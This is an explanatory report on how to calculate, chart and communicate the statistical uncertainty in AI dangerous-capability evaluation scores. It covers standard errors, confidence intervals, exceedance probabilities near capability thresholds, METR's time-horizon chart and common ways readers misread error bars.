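# Visual formats for showing uncertainty in AI safety evaluation results to decision makers

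## What makes an evaluation result uncertain, and what a decision maker needs from it

AI developers and some governments test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Each test produces a score, which is uncertain because a different set of tasks, or a second run on the same set, would probably have produced a different number. Visual formats for uncertainty are ways of drawing a score that show this uncertainty. The most familiar is the error bar, a line through the estimate that marks a range around it. Others fade a colour as values become less plausible, or show possible outcomes as dots or as successive frames of an animation. Researchers have compared these formats mainly in weather forecasting, medicine and statistical graphics, and very little in AI, where the readers are often executives and officials with a decision to make.

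### Who acts on a score

An evaluation scores an AI model on a set of tasks or trials to measure what it can do or tends to do. A safety evaluation tests for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes tests of a model's own output from tests of what people achieve with its help. In an uplift study, for instance, testers attempt the same task with and without the model, and evaluators compare the results.

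A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or some other action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, describes its thresholds in words. For example, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. No automated test measures this ability directly, so OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds", which are test scores at which a model may have reached the level. An internal advisory group reviews the scores and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper testing. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

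In August 2026, OpenAI had to act before it knew whether Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level. After early tests, the company announced that it could not rule this out and was pausing internal work with the model that lacked stricter security controls (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, after more testing, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It released Astra two days later with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

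Governments act on such results too. In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). OpenAI said Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold, but gave uncertainty about unforeseen risks as one reason for a phased release. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, asks developers to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do. Developers who sign the code also agree to leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments and to report to the EU's AI Office.

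### A score of 54 against a threshold of 60

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks once each and solves 54, and its developer has set the capability threshold at 60%. The size of this test is realistic. Specialised tests are expensive to build, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists several with fewer than 100 tasks, including one made up of 75 data-science competitions.

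The developer wants to know how the model would perform beyond these particular tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of similar tasks. The true value is then the share of the whole pool that the model would solve, and 54% is an estimate of it.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that is due to sampling alone. Each task scores 1 or 0. If the model solves a share p of the pool, a single score lies 1 − p from the average with probability p, and p from it with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance, called the variance, is therefore p(1 − p). Using 0.54 as an estimate of the unknown p gives a variance of 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.2484. Averaging over 100 independent tasks divides the variance by 100, and taking the square root returns it to the original scale,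 so the standard error is √(0.2484 / 100) = 0.0498, or 5.0 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many tasks, or 400.

One standard error either side of 54% gives a range of 49% to 59%. Ranges built this way capture the true value in roughly two thirds of repeated studies. A 95% confidence interval is built to capture it in 95% of repeated studies, so it extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9.8 points, either side, from about 44% to 64%. Both ranges describe the same result, but only the wider one includes the 60% threshold.

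### The chance that the model has reached the threshold

Neither range gives the exceedance probability, which is the number a decision maker is most likely to ask for. It is the probability, given the data and stated assumptions, that the true value is at or above the capability threshold.

To calculate the exceedance probability, the analyst first assumes how plausible each true rate was before the test. This assumption is called a prior. The simplest is a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The analyst then weights each rate by how likely it was to produce the observed result. A model with a true rate of 54% would solve exactly 54 of 100 tasks about 8.0% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a true rate of 60% and 0.03% for 70%. These weights form a curve, for which Bowyer and colleagues give the formula Beta(1 + solved, 1 + failed), in this case Beta(55,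 47). The exceedance probability is the share of the area under the curve that lies at 60% or above, which is about 11%, or one chance in nine.

If evaluators repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. The interval from a single study doesn't show how probable any particular value is, because the calculation doesn't include what was plausible beforehand. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly read it that way.

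Adding earlier evidence to the example shows the gap. Suppose a close predecessor solved 14 of 20 tasks from the same pool, and the analyst counts those results as evidence about the new model. The new model's result and confidence interval stay at 54 of 100 and 44% to 64%, but the exceedance probability doubles to about 22%. If the predecessor had solved only 6 of the 20, the probability would fall to about 1%. With a flat prior, the confusion is easy to miss because the middle 95% of the Beta curve runs from 44% to 63%, which nearly matches the confidence interval.

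### Sampling, analysis and validity

The standard error of 5.0 points reflects one kind of uncertainty, which comes from sampling a small number of tasks and having the model try each one once. The score depends partly on which tasks were in the test and partly on chance, since the model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. According to *evalci* (2026), the paper behind a software library for evaluation statistics, two runs of the same model can differ in score by more than the gap developers report between two competing models.

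Running each task more times reduces only the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the model's answers. Miller works through a case in which the tasks range evenly from ones the model never solves to ones it always solves. For 100 such tasks, his formula gives a standard error of 5.0 points with one run per task and 3.5 points with four. Getting below 2.9 points requires more tasks, however many times each one is run.

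Uncertainty also comes from the analyst's choices in turning scores into an estimate and a range. The calculation above treats the 100 tasks as independent, but in real tests they often aren't. MGSM, a mathematics test, contains the same questions in many languages, and a model that fails a question in one language is likely to fail it in others. Miller recomputed standard errors for real results on three tests with a formula that accounts for such groups. With the same data, the standard error grew by a tenth on one test, nearly doubled on MGSM, and tripled on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Applying the MGSM factor of 1.88 to the 54 of 100 gives a standard error of 9.4 points, a 95% interval of about 36% to 72%, and an exceedance probability of about 26%, compared with 11% if the analyst overlooks the grouping.

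Evaluators also have to choose a formula for the interval. The usual one relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve, so it works less well when there are few scores. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of test results with known true values and found that, with 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval captured the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either an interval based on the Beta curve or the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions. For a score of 54 out of 100, the choice hardly matters, because the Wilson interval runs from 44% to 63%, close to the usual one. It matters most for scores near 0% or 100%. A model that solves every task gets a standard error of zero, so the usual interval shows no uncertainty even though some remains.

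Another source of uncertainty is validity, or whether the test measures the danger at all. CSET explains that most safety tests measure stand-ins for the danger. Evaluators can't carry out a biological attack to see whether a model helps, so they check whether it gives accurate information or shortens the planning. A high score on a stand-in may be weak evidence of what an attacker could do, especially if the same information is easy to find elsewhere.

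Some threats to validity inflate the score, such as test questions appearing in the model's training data. OpenAI had this concern about Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company then built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. This deals with the contamination, but so few tasks make the result imprecise. With one attempt per task, a score near 50% would have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

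Other threats lower the score. Evaluators may not draw out everything the model can do, and OpenAI treats any one-off test as a lower bound on ability because better tools and techniques may draw out more later. In the invented case, a six-point improvement would be enough to reach the threshold.

Adding more tasks of the same kind does not make a test more valid, and no standard formula converts doubts about validity into a longer error bar. *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, guidance from the Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit for analysts who advise decision makers, warns that a range that leaves out substantial doubts is misleadingly precise. It recommends putting the two or three most important caveats up front and explaining what they mean for the decision. One way to do this is to rate the evidence in words or symbols. The 11% holds only if the tasks are independent, the flat prior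 is reasonable and the test measures the right thing, and readers cannot learn this from a chart that shows only the figure.

### Reading the result correctly

A decision maker can see from almost any chart that a score of 54 out of 100 means the model solves a little over half of such tasks, with a typical error of 5 points. It is harder to judge the chance that the model has reached the threshold. Here that chance is about 11%, so the model is probably below the threshold, but the chance is too large to ignore. Words alone convey this poorly. OpenAI wrote of Astra that "we cannot rule out" the Critical level, a phrase that would fit a probability of 2% as well as one of 40%.

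A decision maker who reads the probability correctly can still choose badly, because the right action also depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards, an 11% chance of danger may be reason enough to add safeguards. If the safeguards mean stopping a valuable project and the possible harm is modest, going ahead may be better at the same 11%. The action threshold is the probability of danger above which acting is the better choice, given the consequences of both kinds of mistake. It is easily confused with the capability threshold, which is a level of ability (60% in the example), not a level of acceptable risk.

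The consequences of a wrong decision also affect what analysts should draw. The Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit advises them not to use 95% intervals by default, and to discuss with the decision maker which level of risk to plan for, which may not be 5%. A regulator who would release a model at a 5% chance of danger but not at 10% learns little from the ends of a 95% interval, and would do better with a display that shows the 11%.

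## How AI evaluation results are charted today

AI developers often publish scores with no sign of how uncertain they are. When they do add error bars, they usually draw them one standard error either side of the score. For a score of 54 out of 100, that gives a bar from 49% to 59%, just short of the threshold. Arawjo (2026) describes these practices in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, based on an informal look at recent charts from AI companies and evaluators. Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, found 95% intervals only in charts from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. Because the charts were not sampled systematically, the paper gives examples of each practice but no reliable count.

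| Publisher | What the error bar shows | How the publisher labels it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, for a mathematics system | One standard error | Accuracy ± standard error |
| Anthropic, for recent benchmark results | Unclear | "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" |
| Scale AI, which runs public leaderboards | Unclear | No label on the reported scores, and "range" on the full leaderboard |
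| Epoch AI, a research group | One standard error | Labelled in only two views of an interactive chart |
| METR | 95% confidence interval | Labelled when the reader hovers over a point |

Academic papers are no more careful. Arawjo cites a count of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, of which only 16% ran any statistical test.

A missing label on an error bar matters a lot when the score is near a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60% and an unlabelled bar runs from 49% to 59% around a score of 54%. If the bar shows one standard error, the chance that the model has reached the threshold is about 11%. If the same bar shows a 95% interval, the standard error is about 2.5 points and the chance is about 1%. Readers who guess will probably make the dangerous mistake of underestimating this chance, since people tend to treat even a one-standard-error bar as almost certain to contain the true value.

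Anthropic's label also suggests that its error bars may understate the uncertainty. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score each time. Taken literally, "within problems" means that the analyst redraws the model's attempts at each problem but keeps the set of problems fixed. The bar would then reflect the randomness in the model's answers but not the chance involved in which problems were in the test. In Miller's 100-task case with four runs per task, such a bar would extend 2.0 points either side of the score, compared with 3.5 for the full standard error.

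Some safety results reach decision makers only as a category, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level. A model that barely reaches the level gets the same rating as one far beyond it, and readers cannot tell from the rating whether a few more test tasks might have changed it.

### Perfect scores and related tasks

Even a correctly labelled error bar can be badly wrong if the analyst uses the usual standard error formula where it doesn't apply. Suppose a model tries to break into a simulated company network ten times and succeeds every time. The formula gives a standard error of zero for any perfect score, so the chart shows a point at 100% with no error bar, which wrongly suggests that ten attempts leave no uncertainty about the model's true success rate.

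To find a sensible range, the analyst can ask which true rates would make ten straight successes surprising. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of p succeeds ten times in a row with probability p¹⁰. That probability is 35% for a true rate of 90%, 11% for 80%, and 5% for about 74% (the tenth root of 0.05), so the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 74%. The bound is one-sided because the true rate cannot be above 100%, so the analyst puts the whole 5% allowance for error at the lower end.

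A score of zero out of ten also produces no error bar, yet by the same calculation the model's true success rate could be as high as 26%. This case is more worrying for safety because an official who saw only the zero might conclude that the model lacks the ability.

Related tasks, like the translated questions in MGSM, also cause problems in the middle of the scale. Suppose the 100 tasks in the running example are 20 families of five, such as five variations on each of 20 software flaws, and the results of any two tasks in a family have a correlation of 0.3.

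The adjustment comes from the variance of a family's total, which for five independent tasks is five times the variance of one task. Correlation adds a term for each task paired with each of the other four, which multiplies the total's variance by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 2.2, rising from 5.0 to 7.4 points. The 100 tasks therefore give about the same precision as 45 independent ones.

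The score stays at 54 out of 100, but the 95% interval widens from 44%–64% to about 40%–68%, and the probability of exceeding the threshold rises from 11% to about 21%. Even the one-standard-error bar now runs from 47% to 61% and crosses the threshold.

Writing more variations on the same 20 flaws would reduce the standard error only slightly. It would stay above 6.1 points however many tasks the evaluators added to each family, because they would still be sampling only 20 families. Using 40 families with five tasks each would reduce it to 5.2 points.

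Signatories to the European Commission's code agree to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. A developer who sets the margin at the upper end of the 95% interval would allow about 10 points above the score if the tasks were independent, and about 14 if they came in these families. The developer therefore needs to know how the tasks are related before choosing a margin.

### How METR builds its time-horizon chart

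METR's best-known chart uses wider intervals and accounts for task families, so it is a good test of how much careful error bars can convey. It has also reached policymakers. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the chart helped start a campaign for slower AI development whose supporters included US Senator Bernie Sanders.

Each point on the chart is an AI model, placed by its release date and its "50% time horizon", the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025), who introduced this measure, put the best models of early 2025 at around 50 minutes and found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

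METR starts by measuring how long each task takes a person. The January 2026 version of its test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, typically about four attempts per task, and combines the times of the successful attempts using a geometric mean, which is less affected by very long times than an ordinary average is. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

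The AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the probability of success for a task of any length. METR uses a logistic curve, which can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, at h × (1/4)^(1/β).

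Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.6, a curve so shallow that the predicted success rate is still 40% on tasks that take a person 24 hours. As a result, a small change in success makes a large change in the horizon. If the model did slightly better on tasks of every length, so that its success rate on 12-hour tasks rose from 50% to 55%, its 50% horizon would rise to nearly 17 hours.

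METR computes the interval with a three-level bootstrap. It resamples task families, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts within each task, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Because the procedure resamples whole families, a result that depends on unusually good scores in one family gets a wide interval. METR also gives each task in a large family less weight, so that 20 similar tasks don't dominate the fit.

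The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test had become almost too easy to measure the model's ability. Only 19 tasks would take a person longer than eight hours, and none would take longer than 30. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those 19 at least some of the time. With so little data on long tasks, the curve could cross 50% almost anywhere beyond a few hours, and the upper end of the interval is more than twice the length of the longest task.

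In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Most of the Opus 4.6 interval is above 16 hours. The notice is useful because a reader could otherwise take 66 hours as a measured limit.

### What the intervals leave out

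METR's bootstrap covers the choice of tasks and the randomness in the model's attempts. It treats the human times as exact and the logistic curve as the right shape. METR corrected an error in its fitting method that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. In March 2026, after that correction, it tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results, and found that the result for Opus 4.6 changed the most.

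| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Other curve shapes | As low as about 8 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusting for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, the model's 50% horizon fell even though METR improved its results. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve is steeper, the 50% horizon falls to nine hours, and the 80% horizon almost doubles to more than two hours.

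About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by 5–10% for most models but lowers it by 40% for Opus 4.6, almost entirely because of five machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised these five. METR thinks the scores are probably genuine and that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

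Errors in the human completion times are harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Several of the tasks with the longest recorded times probably have times that are too high by chance, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To get a rough estimate of the effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. It could not rule out a reduction in the horizons of anywhere between zero and 60%.

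Each of these choices alone leaves the estimate inside the published interval, and METR concludes that the selection of tasks adds more uncertainty than the analysis. But when the analysis uses only private tasks and also adjusts for errors in the human times, four versions of the curve give estimates between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, two of them just below the interval's lower end of 5.3 hours. Nearly all the changes also lower the 50% horizon. A wide interval shows that the true value may be far from the point estimate, but not that it is more likely to lie in one direction.

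If a developer had set a capability threshold at a horizon of eight hours, Opus 4.6 would be well over it by METR's standard method but under it if only private tasks were counted, a choice METR calls reasonable. A decision maker could not tell from the published point estimate and error bar that whether the model crossed the threshold depended on five tasks.

Two later studies of the same data, both from autumn 2026, help show which parts of the chart are reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, which widened the intervals for individual models by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

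That study also found an effect that raises horizons, while most of the effects METR found lower them. METR drops failed human attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. Treating them as evidence that the task is longer raises horizons by 28–47%. METR considered this and decided against it because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Both positions are defensible, and METR's checks alone are not enough to conclude that the published horizons are too high.

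The stable doubling time supports METR's intended use. One of the original paper's main authors writes that the long-run trend was the important result and that the horizon of any particular model mattered less. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs that model's horizon, which is the part of the chart most sensitive to the analyst's choices.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned METR's assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI with each doubling of the time they take humans. They instead estimated the relationship from data on 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted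 results on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the standard method did.

They recommend publishing two more plots with the horizons. One plots how long each task takes humans against its estimated difficulty for AI, so readers can see flat stretches and scattered points. The other shows each model's predicted success rate at several task lengths. The second seems more useful to decision makers, who may care more about how often a model would succeed at a dangerous task of a given length than about the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

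### How people misread the chart

The hours on the vertical axis of METR's chart measure how long a task would take a person, and AI models that succeed usually finish several times faster. Many readers take the hours to mean how long a model can work on its own, a misreading METR corrects in the first answer on the chart's web page.

Other corrections on the page concern how widely the result applies. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks come mainly from software and related fields. In a follow-up study, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can take over a working day, because the test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The human times are also closer to those of a new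 contractor than to those of an employee who knows the project.

The 50% figure can also be confusing. It could mean that a model reliably solves half of all tasks of that length, or that it has an even chance on each one. In practice, results fall between the two. On tasks about as long as its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. Someone who needs a task done reliably can't use the 50% horizon to decide what to delegate, since some work is worth delegating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

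METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. A model would need 299 successes in a row to put the 95% lower bound on its success rate at 99%, by the same calculation used for ten successes in ten runs.

The same METR author says people also overstate the chart's precision. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true value was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

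The chart's design may contribute. Arawjo praised METR for using 95% intervals but found that the bars were so light they were almost invisible and that readers could see the numbers only by hovering over a point. Reporting "4 hours 49 minutes" also implies accuracy to the minute, although the interval spans more than 18 hours.

These accounts come from people who made the chart or watched others use it, and none measured how many readers made each mistake. Outside observers agree with them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review wrote in November 2026 that people had often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures are complex.

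### The November 2026 update

By autumn 2026, METR needed harder tests. It published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to the rest of the title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can mark, according to Newsroom America.

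The open-ended tasks had to be reported differently. In one, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers judge them. The researchers found none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. Expert ratings like these can capture qualities that a program cannot score. But a reader cannot tell how far apart the two categories are, or how often a second group of researchers would have given the same ratings.

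The main dispute about the original chart is now how far it applies to everyday work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the tasks in METR's original test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data with projections based on METR's measure. For the best models of September 2026, the projection gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, while the internal data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

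The comparison is indirect because METR did not measure the 26.7 hours. Naam converted scores on another index of AI ability into METR's units, and the result is well past the 16 hours at which METR considers its own measurements unreliable. The companies' tasks also differed from METR's, and Newsroom America notes that people disagree about what the gap means. Still, a ratio of more than 100 is far larger than anything in METR's intervals, which describe how a model would do on more tasks like those in the test. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

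## How readers misread error bars and intervals

METR's chart showed how much even a carefully built interval can leave out. Readers also misread what intervals do show. An error bar usually extends the same distance on either side of the estimate, but the drawing doesn't show what its length represents, so readers have to know or guess.

### Four quantities behind one mark

The length of an error bar usually represents one of four quantities. The standard deviation measures how far individual results typically fall from their average. The standard error and the confidence interval describe how precisely the analyst knows the average. A prediction interval is a range expected to contain a single future outcome, such as the model's score on a new test.

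| What the bar shows | 54 of 100 tasks solved | 216 of 400 tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of single-task results | 4% to 104% | 4% to 104% |
| One standard error | 49% to 59% | 51.5% to 56.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 44% to 64% | 49% to 59% |
| 95% prediction interval for the score on 100 new tasks | 40% to 68% | 43% to 65% |

The prediction interval is wider than the confidence interval because both the developer's current score and the future score are subject to chance. Each has a standard error of 5.0 points. Their variances add, which gives √(5.0² + 5.0²) = 7.0 points, and 1.96 times that is 13.8. The standard deviation makes little sense for tasks that a model either solves or fails, which is why it gives an impossible 104% here. It suits results that vary by degree, such as the time an attack takes.

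*Error bars in experimental biology* (Cumming, Fidler and Vaux, 2007) calls standard deviations "descriptive" error bars, and standard errors and confidence intervals "inferential" ones. Collecting more data narrows only the inferential bars. In the table, the larger test has the same standard deviation as the smaller one, and its prediction interval is only slightly narrower because the next test would still have only 100 tasks.

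The bar from 49% to 59%, just short of the 60% threshold, appears in the table both as a standard error and as a 95% interval from the larger test. Scientists have no common convention that tells readers which one a bar shows. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of the journal *Nature Methods* in 2012. Of the error bars counted, 49% showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% had no explanation. Only one bar showed a 95% confidence interval. In machine learning, usage can shift within a single paper. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) equates error bars with confidence intervals in its introduction, then uses them for standard deviations in a figure on the next page.

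Readers can also misread an interval that is labelled correctly. Hofman and colleagues describe a study in which researchers and graduate students endorsed, on average, more than half of a list of false statements about a confidence interval. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) criticise the familiar mistake of thinking that a single 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

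### Judging two scores by whether their bars overlap

Developers often want to know whether a new model is more capable than the last one, and charts usually show a separate error bar for each model. Many readers assume that the difference could be chance if the bars overlap and is real if they don't. This rule is wrong for the two most common kinds of bar. 95% confidence intervals can overlap when the difference is statistically significant, and standard error bars can fail to overlap when it isn't.

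Suppose two models take separate tests of the same size, and both scores have a standard error of s. The difference between the scores has a variance of s² + s², so its standard error is √2 × s, or about 1.41s. Researchers conventionally call a difference "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05, meaning there is less than a 5% probability that two equally able models would differ by at least that much through chance alone. If the difference follows a bell curve, it must exceed 1.96 standard errors of the difference, or 1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.77s.

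If two independent scores each have a standard error of s, their 95% intervals extend 1.96s either side. When the intervals just touch, the scores are 3.92s apart, which is 2.77 standard errors of the difference. The p-value is then about 0.006, well below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Two scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap by more than half the length of one arm.

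If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch, the scores differ by two standard errors. That is only 1.41 standard errors of the difference, which gives a p-value of about 0.16. For p to reach 0.05, the gap between the tips of the bars must be about three quarters of one score's standard error.

If a second model solves 68 of 100 different tasks, its 95% interval runs from 59% to 77% and overlaps the first model's by about five points, even though the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.04). If it solves 64 instead, the one-standard-error bars don't quite overlap, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.15). AI developers who draw error bars mostly show one standard error, so their readers are more likely to see an advance in what may be chance. A regulator who takes overlapping 95% intervals as reassurance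 that a new model is no more dangerous than its predecessor risks overlooking a real difference.

Trained researchers also misread error bars. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) invited researchers who had published journal articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to adjust a figure on a website until two averages with error bars were only just significantly different. Answers from 473 respondents suggested that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions about how error bars relate to significance and did not adequately distinguish standard errors from confidence intervals. The finding probably applies fairly well to AI companies, because these researchers resemble the technical staff who brief executives more than they resemble the general public.

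Many respondents also missed that it matters whether the two averages came from independent groups or from the same people measured twice. AI evaluations usually resemble the second case, because developers give both models the same tasks and the models tend to do badly on the same ones. In the earlier example with scores of 54 and 64, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results across tasks would reduce the standard error of the difference from 6.9 to 4.9 points, and p from 0.15 to 0.04, without changing either error bar on the chart.

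Cumming and Finch (2005), in *Inference by Eye*, offer seven "rules of eye" for reading such figures. One is to look for bars that relate directly to the effect of interest. Here that would be a single interval for the difference, 10 points with a 95% range of 0.4 to 19.6. Showing that interval is better than teaching executives the overlap arithmetic, which doesn't apply when a result is compared with a fixed limit such as 60%, because only one of the two numbers is uncertain.

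### Which values seem likely

Readers also have to judge which values within a range are more plausible, and the shape of the drawing affects their answers. In 2012, the psychologists George Newman and Brian Scholl described one such effect, which they named the within-the-bar bias. They showed people a column whose top marked an average and asked how likely particular values were to belong to the underlying data. People tended to judge a value inside the column more likely than a value the same distance above its top. The bias also influenced decisions. Okan, Garcia-Retamero and Cokely (2018) describe it as robust in *Biasing and debiasing health decisions with bar graphs*.

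If a developer draws the score of 54% as a column rising from zero, a true rate of 48% lies inside the column and one of 60% lies outside it. The two rates are about equally plausible, but a reader with this bias would favour 48% and so underestimate the chance that the model has reached the threshold. The experiments asked about individual data points, not the true value of an average, so we can only guess how large the effect would be here. A dot marks the score just as well and avoids the problem, which is why Hofman and colleagues used dots in their own experiments.

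Some people misread bars more drastically. *The Uniformity Fallacy* describes a method in which viewers draw the data they think lie behind a bar graph of averages. One in five treated the top of the bar as the outer limit of the data instead of the average. One in three drew data spread about evenly over the whole range, although most data cluster near the middle. Reimann (2024), in *Perception of means in bar charts*, reports the within-the-bar bias even without the outer-limit mistake, so correcting one would not necessarily correct the other.

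Evidence is mixed on how likely readers think the different values within an interval are. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, a review by Joslyn and Savelli (2021), cites evidence that people treat all the values as roughly equally likely. Part of that evidence is an experiment in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* (Rinne and Mazzocco, 2013), which gave people prediction intervals for the annual rainfall of invented towns. The review also cites a study of several interval displays in which most participants assumed something close to a bell curve, though those less comfortable with numbers assumed a flatter distribution.

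In the running example, a reader who treated every value inside the bar as equally likely would make a different error depending on which bar was shown. With the 95% interval, 44% to 64%, they would put a fifth of the probability above 60%, almost double the correct 11%. With the one-standard-error bar, which ends at 59%, they would put none there.

Readers misread error bars partly because the bars end abruptly. According to Padilla, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Uncertainty Visualization*, people tend to treat a drawn boundary as a division between categories. For instance, when a map outlines the area a natural disaster may hit, they take the inside as dangerous and places just outside as safe. The ends of error bars can produce the related cliff effect, in which readers' confidence drops sharply at a conventional boundary though the evidence has barely changed. This is one reason for using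 designs that fade out instead.

### The average and the spread of outcomes

A correctly calculated and labelled confidence interval can still mislead readers who use it to judge individual outcomes. Hofman and colleagues tested this with a game in which participants imagined trying to slide a boulder further than an equally skilled opponent to win 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Single slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time. A fair price for raising the chance of winning from 50% to 57% was 17.5 Ice Dollars.

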